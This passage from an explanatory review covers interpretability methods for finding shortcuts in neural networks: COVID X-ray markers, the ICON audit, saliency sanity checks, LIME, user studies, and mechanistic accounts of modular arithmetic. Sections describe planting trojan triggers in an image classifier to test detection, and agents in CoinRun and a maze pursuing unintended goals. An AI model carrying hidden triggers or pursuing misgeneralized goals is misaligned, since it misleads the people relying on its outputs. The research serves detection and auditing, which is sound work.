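The researchers then looked for the specific cues. Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left-right markers, arrows and the edges of the image. The researchers also trained a second kind of network to redraw uninfected patients' X-rays to resemble infected ones, and the reverse. It changed the lungs, as it should, but it often changed the markers and borders too. Finally, they edited images by hand. In one case they swapped the markers between an infected patient's X-ray and an uninfected patient's.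 The predicted odds that the uninfected patient had COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about even. Only about four out of 1,000 random patches of the same size had a larger effect. This was a single pair of images, but it is strong evidence that the marker affected the prediction.

Even 0.70 and 0.76 may overstate how well these networks detect disease. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex and the direction the X-rays took through the body at both the old and new hospitals. If more men than women are infected in both places, a network that relies on sex will do better than chance in both. The researchers concluded that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance. That seems likely, though they inferred it from several experiments rather than measuring the share.

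Researchers can also look for shortcuts by testing the data before training a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each respond to one nuisance, such as the sharpness of the image. If such a network can separate the infected patients in a data set from the uninfected ones, a diagnostic network could learn to use the same cue. Sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, a widely available collection compiled by computer scientists, but not in three collections compiled by medical professionals. The researchers tested only for the nuisances that they had built networks to detect, so the three collections may contain other shortcuts.

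### ICON, an audit method from 2026

A common way to audit a medical classifier is to list the shortcuts it might have learned, such as the patient's sex or the type of scanner, and train a probe for each. But a probe can succeed for a concept the classifier doesn't use, which is a particular risk in medicine because age, income, health and diagnosis are correlated. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, propose considering all the listed concepts together.

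An auditor using ICON needs a few hundred inputs labelled with the correct answer and with every concept on the list. The method divides the variance in a layer's activations across inputs into a share for each concept, a share for the correct answer and an unexplained remainder. It first finds the weighted combinations of concepts that vary most closely with combinations of activations. Then, starting with the largest weight in each combination, it credits each concept only with variance that the stronger ones have not already explained. If sex and income explain some of the same variance and sex has the larger weight, the method credits that variance to sex.

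Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on cases where they knew the right answer. In simulated images with 100 candidate concepts, of which only 15 influenced the network, ICON's error in the layer just before the output was 0.22, on a scale from 0 (exact) to 1 (completely wrong). The best of seven other methods scored 0.39. In the output, one ordinary regression measure was slightly better than ICON. They also added a fake microscope lens to pictures of melanoma, a skin cancer, and trained ten networks with the lens in 0 to 90 percent of these pictures. Across these networks, the lens's share of the importance that ICON assigned to the listed items rose from about zero to 43 percent in the output. For a network trained without the lens, its share was below 1 percent near the output with ICON, but as much as 12 percent with a probe.

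The researchers then audited two networks without knowing whether either had learned a shortcut. One was trained to identify binge drinkers from brain scans of middle-aged and older people, and was right 60.0 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Using ICON, they found that sex explained more of the network's output than any other concept, and that drinking explained almost nothing beyond what sex explained. When they retrained the network on a sample in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, its accuracy fell to 53.3 percent. Part of the drop might come from having fewer scans to train on, and the remaining 3.3 points above chance could reflect either real signs of drinking or another shortcut. Even so, the original accuracy figure alone would have misled a user about how well the network could detect binge drinking.

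The other network estimated people's ages from brain scans, with an average error of 2.89 years. ICON attributed about 77 percent of the variation in the network's output to actual age, and the other concepts it ranked highly together added less than 1 percent. A probe had ranked employment status and sex just behind age. Two further tests supported ICON. For six concepts, the researchers could assemble scans that broke the concept's usual link with age, and the network's error did not change significantly on them. A more sensitive statistical test found that three concepts had a small influence beyond age, the same three that ICON had ranked highest after age.

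The figure that matters for ruling out shortcuts is the remaining 22 percent or so of the variation, which neither age nor any of the 30 listed concepts explained. It may come from concepts missing from the list, or from listed ones that the network encodes in a way that a linear method can't capture. Rane and colleagues say that ICON can't distinguish these cases or discover a concept nobody listed. ICON gives shared variance to the strongest concept, which reduces false alarms but risks missing a weaker shortcut that the network uses. The method would not help with the original tank photographs, because it would find no separate variance to assign to tank or cloud.

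### Shortcuts that nobody found

These cases show that accurate classifiers can depend on cues their designers never intended, and that inspecting a classifier sometimes reveals them. They are weaker evidence that inspection does so reliably. The first sign of trouble with the X-ray networks was a poor score at another hospital, which heat maps and edited images later helped to explain. The asthma problem was found in a different model. ICON's users had put sex on their list in advance. Examining a classifier turned up a cue that nobody had thought of only in the cases of the horse tag and the aeroplane padding.

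We also can't tell from these cases how often inspection fails, because researchers publish when they find a shortcut, and a network whose shortcut they missed looks the same in the literature as a network without one. A few misses are known because someone looked again with a better tool, as with the aeroplane padding and chest pain. In another example, from Zech and colleagues, a network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays from its ward X-rays every time. The researchers didn't notice that the emergency department's X-rays were stored with black and white reversed until they went through the images by hand.

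These reports still give a good argument for inspection, because some shortcuts work everywhere. Zech and colleagues warn that a network meant to detect collapsed lungs might learn to detect chest tubes instead, since doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting one. The network would do well at every hospital that treats patients this way but fail on those who had just arrived and most needed the diagnosis. Data from another hospital would not expose this mistake or the similar one about asthma, but inspecting what the model relied on might. To find out how often inspection succeeds, researchers need networks with known flaws, which they usually get by planting the flaws themselves.

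## Experiments that plant a false cue and test whether explanations reveal it

Researchers plant a false cue by making an irrelevant feature match the label in the training data. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) put every bird in their training pictures against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. To confirm that it had learned the backgrounds, they tested it on pictures of skies and bamboo forests with no animals in them. It gave 97 percent of these pictures the label that matched their background.

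Once researchers know that a network relies on the background, they can score an explanation by comparing a heat map with the known position of the cue, or by showing the explanation to people who don't know about the flaw and counting how many find it. They also need a second network without the flaw, because a method that indicated a shortcut in every network would detect every flawed one but couldn't distinguish them from sound ones.

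### How heat maps and LIME work

Many heat maps start from the gradient. In training, the gradient measures how the loss changes with each weight. For a heat map, researchers calculate how the score S for a class changes with each pixel of an image x:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

A pixel gets a large value in the gradient map if a slight change in its brightness would change the score a lot. For a network with two inputs and the score S = 5x₁ + 0.1x₂, the map is (5, 0.1) for every image, so the first input stands out. In a deep network the map differs from image to image, because the gradient only describes small changes around one image. If the score has levelled off, a pixel can matter a lot and still have a gradient near zero.

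*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this basic map and several variants. Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Integrated gradients starts from a blank image, gradually turns it into the real one, and adds up the gradients along the way. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation works back through the network like the ordinary gradient but discards negative values at each layer, which produces crisp, attractive pictures. Grad-CAM uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels, so its maps are coarser.

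LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs only the network's outputs. Like TREPAN, it fits a readable stand-in to the network's answers, but the stand-in only has to be right near one input. For a photograph, it works as follows:

1. The program divides the photograph into patches of similar pixels.
2. It makes many copies with a random selection of patches greyed out, and records the network's score f(z) for each copy z.
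3. It gives each copy a weight, π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original x and σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance.
4. It fits a formula g that adds a fixed amount for each visible patch, choosing the amounts to make the sum of π(z)(f(z) − g(z))² as small as possible. Only a limited number of patches, such as ten, may have an amount other than zero.

Suppose a photograph has two patches, a husky and some snow, and the network's score for "wolf" is 0.9 when the snow is visible and 0.1 when it is greyed out. If each patch counts as 1 when visible and 0 when greyed out, the formula 0.1 + 0.8 × snow + 0 × husky exactly fits the scores for all four possible copies of the photograph, and LIME highlights the snow.

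Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers simple enough to show which words they used. They trained these classifiers to judge book and DVD reviews, allowing each to use at most ten words per review. On average, LIME's explanations included more than 90 percent of the words used. They also noted that if a network labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no selection of patches can explain why, because the sepia covers the whole image.

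### Heat maps that survive scrambled weights

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested heat maps without planting a cue. They reasoned that a map meant to explain what a network has learned should change if that learning is destroyed. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, one block of layers at a time from the output backward, and drew a new map after each step.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should. The maps from guided backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, did not change, however much of the network the researchers scrambled. Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. When the researchers distinguished pixels that counted for the class from those that counted against it, the numbers in these maps soon bore no relation to the original ones. But the maps still showed the outline of the bird in the test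 photograph after the researchers had scrambled several blocks of the network, so a person looking at them could easily have missed the change.

In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95 percent of them. These networks had learned nothing general about handwritten digits and did no better than chance on new ones, but their guided backpropagation maps still highlighted most of the digit.

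Some of these maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a network. Gradient × input has a similar weakness. A black pixel has the value zero, so its product is zero whatever the network does, and a white digit on a black background will always appear in the map. The outline of a bird in a heat map may therefore only reproduce the photograph, without showing that the network recognised the bird.

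*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* repeated the scrambling on another network and found that more methods failed, including a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, the family of methods that had first pointed to the horse tag.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that whether a method passes the checks depends on the images used. In its tasks, each image contained several objects, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps looked clearly different from those of a randomized network, so it passed, as did the plain gradient. This is a good reason not to dismiss a method after one failed test. The original result still matters to anyone who has only photographs of single objects, because the maps of a trained and a randomized network can look the same for such images.

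The scrambling test has since become a routine check on new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) scrambled the layers of an image classifier that produces its own heat maps and found that the maps changed greatly. Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the model's weights. The map could still highlight the wrong thing, so researchers also need planted cues.

### When the user does not know what to look for

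For the birds and dogs, Adebayo and colleagues compared 15 kinds of heat map with reference maps of the known answer, using a visual similarity index that is close to 0 for two random images and 1 for identical ones. When the reference was based on the method's own map of the background without an animal, every method scored between 0.78 and 0.98. When the reference marked the whole background evenly, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.1. The heat maps revealed the shortcut, but their scores depended heavily on what the researchers counted as a correct map.

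That experiment was an easy test of the methods because every test image contained the cue and the researchers knew where to look. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the case where an engineer doesn't know there is a cue. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted one of three cues: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, every image of a child before puberty had the tag.

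To confirm that a network relied on a cue, the researchers took images that lacked the cue and that the network had not assigned to the class associated with it. They added the cue and counted how many images switched to that class. They treated a network as flawed if more than 85 percent switched, and as normal if fewer than 10 percent switched for every cue and class.

When an image contained the tag, heat maps of the flawed networks usually marked it, but so did heat maps of normal networks. For gradient maps of hand X-rays, the similarity to a picture of the tag alone was 0.65 for the flawed network and 0.56 for the normal one. For dogs, the figures were 0.71 and 0.76, so the tag stood out slightly more in maps of the network that did not rely on it. An engineer could not tell from such a map whether the tag affected the output. None of the heat maps reliably revealed reliance on the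 blur.

An engineer who doesn't suspect that a network relies on a tag might never look at an image that has one. To simulate this, the researchers compared the flawed and normal networks' maps on images without any cue. For three of the four methods, the similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak by the researchers' rule of thumb, so the flaw altered the maps. This would hardly help the engineer, because she has no second network to compare with, and a map of an image without the tag cannot mark the tag.

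They also tested TCAV. The user supplies examples of a concept, and the method measures how strongly the score for a class responds when the activations move in that concept's direction. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them, but it missed the blur even when the user tested for it. It raised fewer false alarms than the heat maps. When the planted cue was not on the user's list of concepts, the results for the other concepts gave no statistically reliable sign that anything was wrong. ICON, the 2026 audit method, also depends on such a list.

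A third kind of explanation ranks training images by how much they influenced an output. It pointed to images with the planted cue, but only if the user asked about an image that contained the cue.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may reveal a cue the user does not know about. It proposes a score for comparing all kinds of explanation. Whether an explanation reveals the cue depends on what "reveal" means, because explanations can differ measurably between a flawed and a normal network without a person being able to name the flaw.

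### What people do with explanations

The best-known experiment with people used LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues chose 20 photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and deliberately trained a bad classifier on them. On 60 more photographs it answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They then showed 27 graduate students, all of whom had taken a course in machine learning, ten of its predictions. Eight were right. The two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered the same questions again after seeing LIME's explanations of the same ten pictures:

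| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped, but 12 students had already suspected snow from the predictions alone, which they could do because both mistakes involved it. Some of the other 13 might have worked it out by looking at the pictures again without explanations, but no comparison group did this. The students never saw explanations of a good classifier, so the experiment does not show how often they would have suspected a cue that the classifier did not use.

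A less famous experiment in the same paper is more impressive because nobody had planted the flaw. A classifier trained to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism was right on 94.0 percent of held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22 percent of the training posts, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. The classifier was right on only 57.3 percent of web pages from other sources. A version trained without many of these words scored lower on the held-out posts (88.6 percent) but higher on the web pages (69.0 percent).

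Ribeiro and colleagues asked people without expertise in machine learning to compare explanations of the two classifiers, and most picked the better one. Other participants marked words for deletion, and retraining without those words made the worse classifier more accurate on the web pages. Each sequence of three rounds took about 11 minutes of participants' time. Participants needed no warning about headers because anyone can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion, whereas a highlighted area of an X-ray is much harder to judge.

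In the birds-and-dogs study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. The participants saw photographs, the network's predictions and heat maps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the network, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). With three kinds of heat map, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a normal network and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on backgrounds. Most participants who saw the network that relied on backgrounds said the map did not highlight what they expected, so they were using the maps, but some of them still recommended the network.

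Participants rejected networks much more firmly when the researchers had trained them on wrong labels or scrambled their top layer, but they did so mostly because the predictions were wrong, and they rarely mentioned the heat maps. This is sensible, but it means that a high rejection rate in such a study need not show that the explanations worked. Explanations matter most when a network relies on a shortcut and still predicts correctly, and participants were unsure about those networks.

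The 2022 study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers told some of them about possible false cues and left the others uninformed. A control group saw only predictions. The median ratings, on the same scale, were:

| What participants saw | Normal network, not told | Flawed network, not told | Normal network, told | Flawed network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
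| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants who saw only predictions and had no warning rated the flawed network as highly as the normal one. With heat maps or TCAV, uninformed participants lowered their median rating of the flawed network from 4 to 3, which is doubt but not rejection. Influential training images made them equally doubtful about both networks. Only the group that used TCAV and knew about the possible cues had a median below 3. Medians on a five-point scale are crude, and the control group's higher rating for the flawed network after a warning suggests considerable noise. But the results give little reason to think an unsuspecting engineer would have stopped the flawed network from being deployed.

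### Recovering planted triggers

A heat map can reveal a planted cue only if the image contains it. Feature synthesis methods make their own images by adjusting a picture step by step to increase one of the network's outputs. If a network has learned to associate forks with the label "cicada", a picture adjusted to raise the "cicada" score might start to look like a fork.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, to test whether explanations would reveal them. A trojan is a hidden rule that makes a network give a particular wrong output when a particular trigger appears in the input. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face. Four were styles, such as redrawing the whole image in the texture of jellybeans. The other four were everyday objects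 already in the photograph, such as a fork. The researchers altered about one training image in 3,000 for each patch or style and relabelled about one in 1,500 for each object. The network's accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

They first tested 16 heat-map methods on images that already contained the patches, which made the task easier. Most had little success beating an edge detector at marking the patch. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the output changes, beat it consistently.

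Next they used nine synthesis methods to make pictures for each trojan. They showed each method's pictures to 100 people, who had to choose the trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. Averaged over each kind of trigger, the percentages of people who chose correctly were:

| Method | Patches | Styles | Objects | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches from an image generator, adjusted one by one (RFLA-Perturb) | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
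| Patches from a retrained image generator (RFLA-Gen) | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| Search for similar natural images (SNAFUE) | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| Pictures that excite the output neuron, drawn by a small network | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Patches adjusted pixel by pixel | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| Pictures that excite inner neurons, drawn by a small network | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| TABOR, a trojan detector | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
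| Pictures that excite the output neuron, built from waves | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Pictures that excite inner neurons, built from waves | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Pictures from all nine methods together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

Recognition rates varied widely between triggers, which the averages don't show. With the retrained generator, everyone recognised the sandwich but only 1 percent recognised the fork, compared with 98 percent for the fork with RFLA-Perturb. Combining methods protects against such failures, although the combination's lead over the best single method was not statistically significant. Pictures of the ten inner neurons that most affected the target class helped people less than pictures of the output neuron. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network recognises a trigger through a pattern across many neurons, so pictures of single neurons mostly show distractions.

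Stronger triggers were not easier to find. The style triggers worked on 82 to 100 percent of images and the object triggers on only 31 to 43 percent, yet people found the object triggers far more often. TABOR's 27 percent for styles is probably a coincidence. Its pictures looked like noise, and the researchers suspect the noise happened to resemble the right option more than the wrong ones.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up contest in which a modified version of the patch generator beat the record of 49 percent. Contestants also tried to name four secret triggers, which were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two methods found all four, two others found three each, and SNAFUE found one. Casper and colleagues conclude that current methods can recover patches and objects, but that styles remain hard to recover.

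Both methods that found all four secret triggers used a similar network without trojans for comparison. One of them, TextCAVs, measures a network's sensitivity to thousands of named concepts and lists those to which the suspect network is more sensitive than the clean one. This can find an unknown trigger, but it requires a clean network. A hospital whose X-ray classifier has learned a shortcut usually has no version trained on the same task without the shortcut, and any network it trains on the same data may learn the shortcut too.

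### How closely planted flaws resemble real ones

These detection rates are more informative than case reports because they include the failures, but it is less certain how well they carry over to real flaws. Casper and colleagues note that networks tend to learn trojans as unusually strong associations, so real flaws may be harder to find. Their tests also supplied the output that the trojan affected, and the multiple-choice questions limited the answer to eight options. But some real flaws may be easier to find, because a shortcut such as a hospital tag may appear in thousands of images that anyone can inspect, while a trojan's trigger is rare in the data.

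SNAFUE also found flaws that nobody had planted. In an ordinary network, for example, adding a young child to a picture of a tandem bicycle made the network classify it as a tricycle, presumably because children often appear with tricycles in the training photographs. Because nobody planted these flaws, nobody can tell how many similar ones SNAFUE missed. Even when the researchers put the four planted patch triggers themselves among the images to be searched, SNAFUE included the right one in its top ten in only two cases.

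Recent experiments vary the strength of the cue. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) places an item of clothing on a photographic background in each image, and the false cue is a coloured patch, the background itself or a tint over the whole image. The cue matches the class in 50, 80 or 95 percent of training images, where 10 percent would be chance. A second test set assigns the cue at random, so researchers can measure how much accuracy depends on it. The tint is useful because most earlier methods have failed on cues that fill the image, such as the blur and the styles. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) also varies how many training images carry a planted patch, and then checks whether a method can trace a wrong answer back to the patch in particular training images.

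Researchers can also try to establish ground truth by removing shortcuts. *GridVQA-X* (2026) describes a test for models that answer questions about pictures, such as which object lies to the left of another. A program adds distracting objects that share the target's colour or shape, so a model cannot find the answer from colour or shape alone. If the model still answers correctly, the researchers infer that it used the spatial relation, though it could have used a shortcut they did not block.

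The most encouraging new result is in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, which presents a program that looks for sounds that recur in the parts of a recording that mattered to the output, then describes them in words. The user does not have to name a cue first. The program clearly identified three of the four planted cues that the classifiers had come to rely on. For the fourth, wind, it reported only "a continuous sound". It raised no false alarms for classifiers that had learned no shortcut. Four cues are too few for a reliable detection rate, and all were distinct background sounds, but the heat maps of 2022 failed at this task.

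For text, *UNMASK* (2026) describes a way to screen candidate cues before testing them with edited texts. The program collects training texts that contain the cue but don't have the label it usually accompanies, and checks how often the classifier wrongly assigns that label. For example, the word "popcorn" might appear mostly in positive film reviews. If the classifier labels 60 of 200 negative reviews containing "popcorn" as positive, but only 20 of 200 negative reviews without it, the difference is about five standard errors, and the word is worth investigating. The test needs examples in which the cue and the label disagree, and the original tank photographs included none.

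### Coins and cheese

The same design works for testing which goal an agent's network pursues. In the video game CoinRun, the planted cue was the coin's fixed place at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it.

The failure is hard to measure because an agent running to the right will often hit the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels reached the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. This small difference may be only because the trained agent was better at dodging monsters and lava.

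The original researchers made a similar comparison in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by counting how often an agent would run into an invisible coin. The agent missed the real coin less often than this predicted, so it may not have ignored the coin entirely. The more often they placed the coin at random in training, the less often the agent ran past it. Other researchers repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that a little variety in coin placement could be enough. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level also collected coins placed elsewhere.

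In *Understanding RL Vision*, researchers identified parts of a CoinRun agent's network that responded to particular objects, then edited the network based on what they found. If their interpretation was correct, an edit that affected one kind of hazard should make the agent fail at that hazard in particular. They recorded which hazards made the edited agents fail, and the results supported their interpretation. This is stronger evidence than a plausible heat map because the interpretation led to a prediction that could have been wrong.

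They also propose a diversity hypothesis, that networks become easier to interpret as their training environments become more varied, and offer some evidence for it. If they are right, inspection may be least reliable when training doesn't vary enough to separate the intended concept from a false cue, which is when inspection is most needed. CoinRun's levels varied in their layout and hazards, but the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent had no reason to develop separate, readable features for "coin" and "end of the level".

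*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) reports signs of two goals in one network. The network controlled a mouse that had learned to find cheese placed towards the top right of the maze in training. Some of the network's channels, each a grid of activations from one filter, tracked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced these activations with ones recorded in a maze where the cheese was somewhere else. This could redirect the mouse, which is evidence that the network both encodes the cheese's position and uses it. But when the replacement activations came from mazes with cheese at the bottom right, the mouse usually headed for the top right instead. The cheese's location in training still affected where the mouse went, so finding the channels that track the cheese did not show that the cheese was its only goal.

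## Small networks whose whole computation has been worked out

To show by inspection that a network has learned one thing and nothing else, researchers would have to account for every part that affects its output. Nobody did this for the maze-solving network. Researchers have come close only with a few very small networks that do mathematical exercises.

### Adding numbers as angles

Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 = 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to do these sums. A transformer is the kind of network behind today's language models. Its attention part combines information from the two numbers and passes the result to a layer of 512 neurons. The network then scores each of the 113 possible answers. The researchers trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769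 possible pairs. It first memorised these, and began to get the other pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

The trained network adds a and b in four steps:

1. It turns each number into an angle, 2πka/113 for a and 2πkb/113 for b, and stores the cosine and sine. It does this for several whole numbers k, called frequencies.
2. It finds the cosine and sine of the two angles' sum using the identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.
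3. It gives each candidate answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is 1 if c is right and lower if it is wrong.
4. It adds up each candidate's scores across the frequencies and picks the highest total.

The same method works for 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the answer is 2. At frequency 1, each number is 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees further round the circle than the last, so 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 at 205.7. The cosine of the sum is (−0.22 × −0.90) − (−0.97 × −0.43), or about −0.22. Both 2 and 5 have that cosine, but the sine comes out at +0.97, which only fits 2. With frequencies 1 and 2, the scores are:

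| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The second frequency widens the gap between the right answer's score and the best wrong answer's from 0.38 to 1.60. With 113 numbers, the network needs the extra frequencies because any single one gives some wrong answer a score of 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If it weighted them equally, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

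Nanda and colleagues first suspected this algorithm because activations throughout the network rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs increased. They then tested it by replacing or deleting parts of the computation:

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| 433 of the 512 neurons replaced by simple wave formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Everything in the output deleted except the five frequencies | 0.00000007 |
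| Everything in the neuron layer deleted except ten directions (a cosine and a sine for each frequency) | 0.00000012 |
| Those ten directions deleted | 5.27 |

Guessing at random would give a loss of 4.73. The last row is evidence of use, like the interventions on the maze network. The two rows above it bear on exclusion, because the researchers deleted everything their account left out and the network worked slightly better. Like the M-of-N rules, their account therefore describes a cleaner calculation than the one the network performs. That hardly matters here, since anyone can run the network on all 12,769 pairs and check the answers. The network also accepts only numbers from 0 to 112, so there are no new kinds of input where it could follow another rule.

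Inspection also revealed that the network gradually came to rely on the five frequencies instead of memorised answers between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data. Test scores did not show this change, since the loss on unseen pairs stayed flat throughout. The researchers could measure it only because they already knew the frequencies from the finished network.

They write that the analysis took "significant amounts of manual effort". They showed that the neurons produce the waves for a + b, but not how neurons that can only add, scale and cut off negative values multiply cosines. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains the multiplication by treating the layer as numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up the areas of many narrow strips. Each neuron contributes a strip, and the total approximates the wave that the next step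 uses.

### The Clock and the Pizza

An explanation of one network may be wrong for another that gives the same answers. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two transformers to add modulo 59, one standard and one with its attention fixed to always weight both numbers equally. Both networks got every sum right and placed the numbers on circles. The standard one added angles, a method the researchers call the Clock, but the other used a different method, which they call the Pizza.

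The Pizza uses the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 5 and the midpoint of 2 and 4 both lie on the line from the centre to 3, and all other pairs that add up to 6 have midpoints on the same line. Finding the line therefore gives the sum. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. In the formula for the scores, this weakness appears as an extra factor:

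Clock: cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59)

Pizza: |cos(πk(a − b)/59)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59)

The factor is close to zero when a and b are nearly opposite on a circle. The network compensates by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the network's accuracy fell to 32.8 percent. With three, it was 91.4 percent, compared with 100 percent for the Clock network.

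For each circle of the Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained more than 99 percent of the variance in the scores. The Clock formula was wrong for this network but still explained about 75 percent. A researcher who had tried only the Clock formula might have attributed the remaining quarter to noise.

Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention continuously and found that networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, at a point that depended on the network's width. Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34 percent of their one-layer networks with perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in clean circles, and the share was between 6 and 12 percent for those with two to four layers. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers did not explain most of those algorithms.

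How much these differences matter depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks both carry out one abstract algorithm. Neurons of one frequency narrow the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and several frequencies together leave only one. This may be enough detail for someone who only wants to know that a network adds. But the Pizza, unlike the Clock, is weak on nearly opposite numbers, so anyone looking for likely errors would need the lower-level account.

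### Two explanations of one network

Two teams disagreed about how the same kind of network performs group multiplication. The group consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and the product of two rearrangements is the single rearrangement equivalent to doing one after the other. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer to output the product of any two rearrangements.

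Every rearrangement can be written as a matrix, a square grid of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them and compares the result with the matrix for each candidate answer. Adding angles is a special case in which the matrices are rotations. In one network, two families of matrices explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the scores, and keeping only that part of the scores lowered the loss by 70 percent. Deleting the product of the main family's matrices from the neurons raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Networks trained from different random seeds often learned different families.

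Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. They found no sign that the network multiplies matrices, except for a trivial family in which each matrix is a single number. Instead, they found neurons that sort rearrangements into sets called cosets, such as all the rearrangements that move the first object to third place.

One neuron helps check whether two rearrangements together move an object from position 1 to position 5. They do if the first moves it from 1 to some position j and the second moves it from j to 5. The neuron receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 from the first rearrangement if that rearrangement moves the object to position 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, respectively. It receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 from the second if the position moved to 5 is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The two numbers cancel exactly when the positions match. If the total is positive,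 the neuron becomes active, which rules out a move from 1 to 5. Other neurons, with reversed signs, become active when the total is negative. There are 25 such checks, one for each pair of starting and ending positions, and together they identify the product of the two rearrangements.

This account led to a prediction that the matrix account did not. If all that matters is whether the total is zero, the network should do better with neurons that respond to negative totals as well as positive ones. When Stander and colleagues made this change in 128 networks, accuracy stayed perfect and the loss fell sharply. Also as predicted, reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both had no effect. They also argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted their account equally well, because the number of cosets that two rearrangements share is correlated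 with the matrix comparison.

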